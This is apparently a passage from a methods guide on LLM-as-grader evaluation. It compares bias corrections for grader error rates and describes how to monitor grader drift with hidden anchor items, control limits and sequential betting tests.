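| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so the raw comparison ranked the two models in the wrong order. The shared correction then divided this error by Qwen's J of about 0.38, which made it about 2.6 times as large. The corrected interval excluded zero by a wide margin, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt the result.

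The task may explain part of the difference in sensitivity. The graders saw each system's reasoning without its final answer and had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and led to the correct option. If Gemma often reached the right option with thin or faulty reasoning, the graders had good reason to fail those responses, but the study counted the failures as errors. A team would have the same problem if its labels and grading instructions measured slightly different things.

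The PPI++ estimates correctly showed Gemma ahead, but they made its lead about three times too large. With twice as many labels, the estimated leads were 14.2 and 13.3 points for the two graders, and both intervals excluded the true value. Fiedler attributes this to the graders' poor quality, but all of these estimates used the same random division of the questions. An unlucky division could also explain the error, since PPI++ should be nearly unbiased when the labeled questions are chosen at random.

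In maths, Gemma was only 0.3 points ahead. The intervals for the difference in J included zero, so sharing a correction seemed defensible. But with Mistral Large as the grader, the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and its interval again excluded zero. PPI++ put Gemma 0.9 points behind, with an interval that included the true difference. On law questions, Mistral Large passed 72% of Gemma's answers and 70% of Qwen's, although only 33% and 31% were correct. The raw difference was almost exactly right because the two errors of about 39 points cancelled out, so an accurate comparison is not evidence that either system's pass rate is accurate.

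Fiedler asks researchers to state whether they shared error rates between systems. When J is low or clearly differs between systems, researchers should make a weaker claim rather than search for the correction that gives the most favourable result. Sixty labels are too few to justify sharing error rates, so a team comparing two systems should label outputs from both.

### A monitoring routine

The team should mix the anchors into normal batches, with the same format as ordinary outputs and no marker, so that they look ordinary to the grader. The team should also keep them out of prompts, rubric examples and public files. Otherwise, a provider might train a later model on them, and that model could reproduce the labels without grading any better.

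To set a control limit, the team runs the unchanged grader on the anchors about 20 times and calculates the mean score of each run. If these means average 3.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05 (invented data), limits of three standard deviations are 3.45 and 3.75, so a new version's mean of 3.9 triggers an alarm. The limits should reflect only the variation between runs, because the anchors stay the same. Limits calculated from the spread between anchors, which has a standard deviation of 0.8, would be about 3.16 and 4.04, too wide to detect the change to 3.9.

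Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. An unchanged grader checked every week for a year has about a 13% chance of at least one false alarm with limits of three standard deviations, and about a 91% chance with limits of two. Li tested a common mistake of this kind, repeating a significance test after each new anchor score, and found false alarms in 75% of simulated streams in which nothing had changed.

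Li's alternative works like a series of bets. The stake starts at 1, and after each anchor score a formula multiplies it by

1 + bet × (usual gap between grader and human − current gap)

The size of each bet depends only on earlier scores, and a second stake with the opposite sign detects changes in the other direction. If the grader hasn't changed, the average multiplier is 1, so the chance that a stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, no matter how often it is checked. Five rubric items and two directions give ten stakes, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%. In the simulations, the method raised false alarms in 3% of streams.

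Detecting small changes takes many anchor scores. Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 anchors and one anchor score for every 20 ordinary outputs, the method detected the change in only 4 of 60 streams. With 200 anchors and one anchor score for every five outputs, it detected the change in all 60 streams on one dataset and 50 on another, typically after about 500 outputs. A team with 60 anchors should expect to detect only large changes. If the team knows the date of an update, it should score every anchor before and after that date instead of waiting for an alarm.

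A grader that becomes stricter can also make an unchanged system appear to get worse. When Li scored too few anchors, the system alarm usually went off first, and the method wrongly attributed 48 of 60 grader-only changes to the system. If scores on new outputs change, the team should therefore check the anchors before concluding that the system is responsible.

| Anchor scores | Scores on new outputs | What the team should do |
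|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | Continue, with occasional new labels |
| Stable | Changed | Label a random sample of new outputs |
| Changed | Stable | Re-estimate the grader's error rates, since a change in quality may be hidden |
| Changed | Changed | Re-estimate the error rates, regrade, then judge the system |

Besides the mean anchor score, the team should chart the spread of the scores and the number of known failures that the grader passes. The mean can stay the same even if a new version of the grader scores good anchors higher and bad ones lower, or gives every anchor the previous mean score.

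Anchor items can become invalid over time. If a government scheme's deadline changes, an answer that was right last year is now wrong, and a grader that fails it has not drifted. The team should retire such anchors, along with any that have leaked. If one anchor's score jumps while the others hardly move, the team should read that item before dropping it, because routinely removing anchors whose scores change would also remove evidence of drift. New anchors should be added while most of the old ones are still in use, so that the same grader version scores both. It is best to link each new version directly to the human labels or the original scores, because error accumulates over a chain of links. If each link has a standard error of 0.10 points and the errors are independent, a chain of four has a standard error of 0.20.

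### Stable anchors and new outputs

Anchors help detect grader drift because they never change, but for the same reason they can't contain faults that appear only in later outputs. If a new system starts to invent sources, which the old one never did, the grader could pass every answer with invented sources while still scoring every anchor as before. The reported pass rate might even rise.

Fiedler's biology results are an example of this. Anchors taken from Qwen's answers would not have shown that Mistral Large's grades were almost uninformative about Gemma's answers, since the grader itself had not changed. The type of task matters too. The Mistral version that gave 93% of research proposals the same score still distinguished good from bad when Zhang and Yang had it review code, so anchors made of code would not have revealed the collapse in its proposal scores.

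The team therefore needs fresh random labels whenever it changes the system's model or prompt, when users start to ask for different things, or when the system's scores change but the anchor items' scores don't. Suppose 30 new labels include six bad answers. If grader A's specificity were still 0.75, it would catch two or fewer of the six only about 4% of the time, so a result that low would be a reason to stop relying on the old error rates. The team can then add the bad answers that grader A missed to the anchor set and use them to test later versions of the grader.
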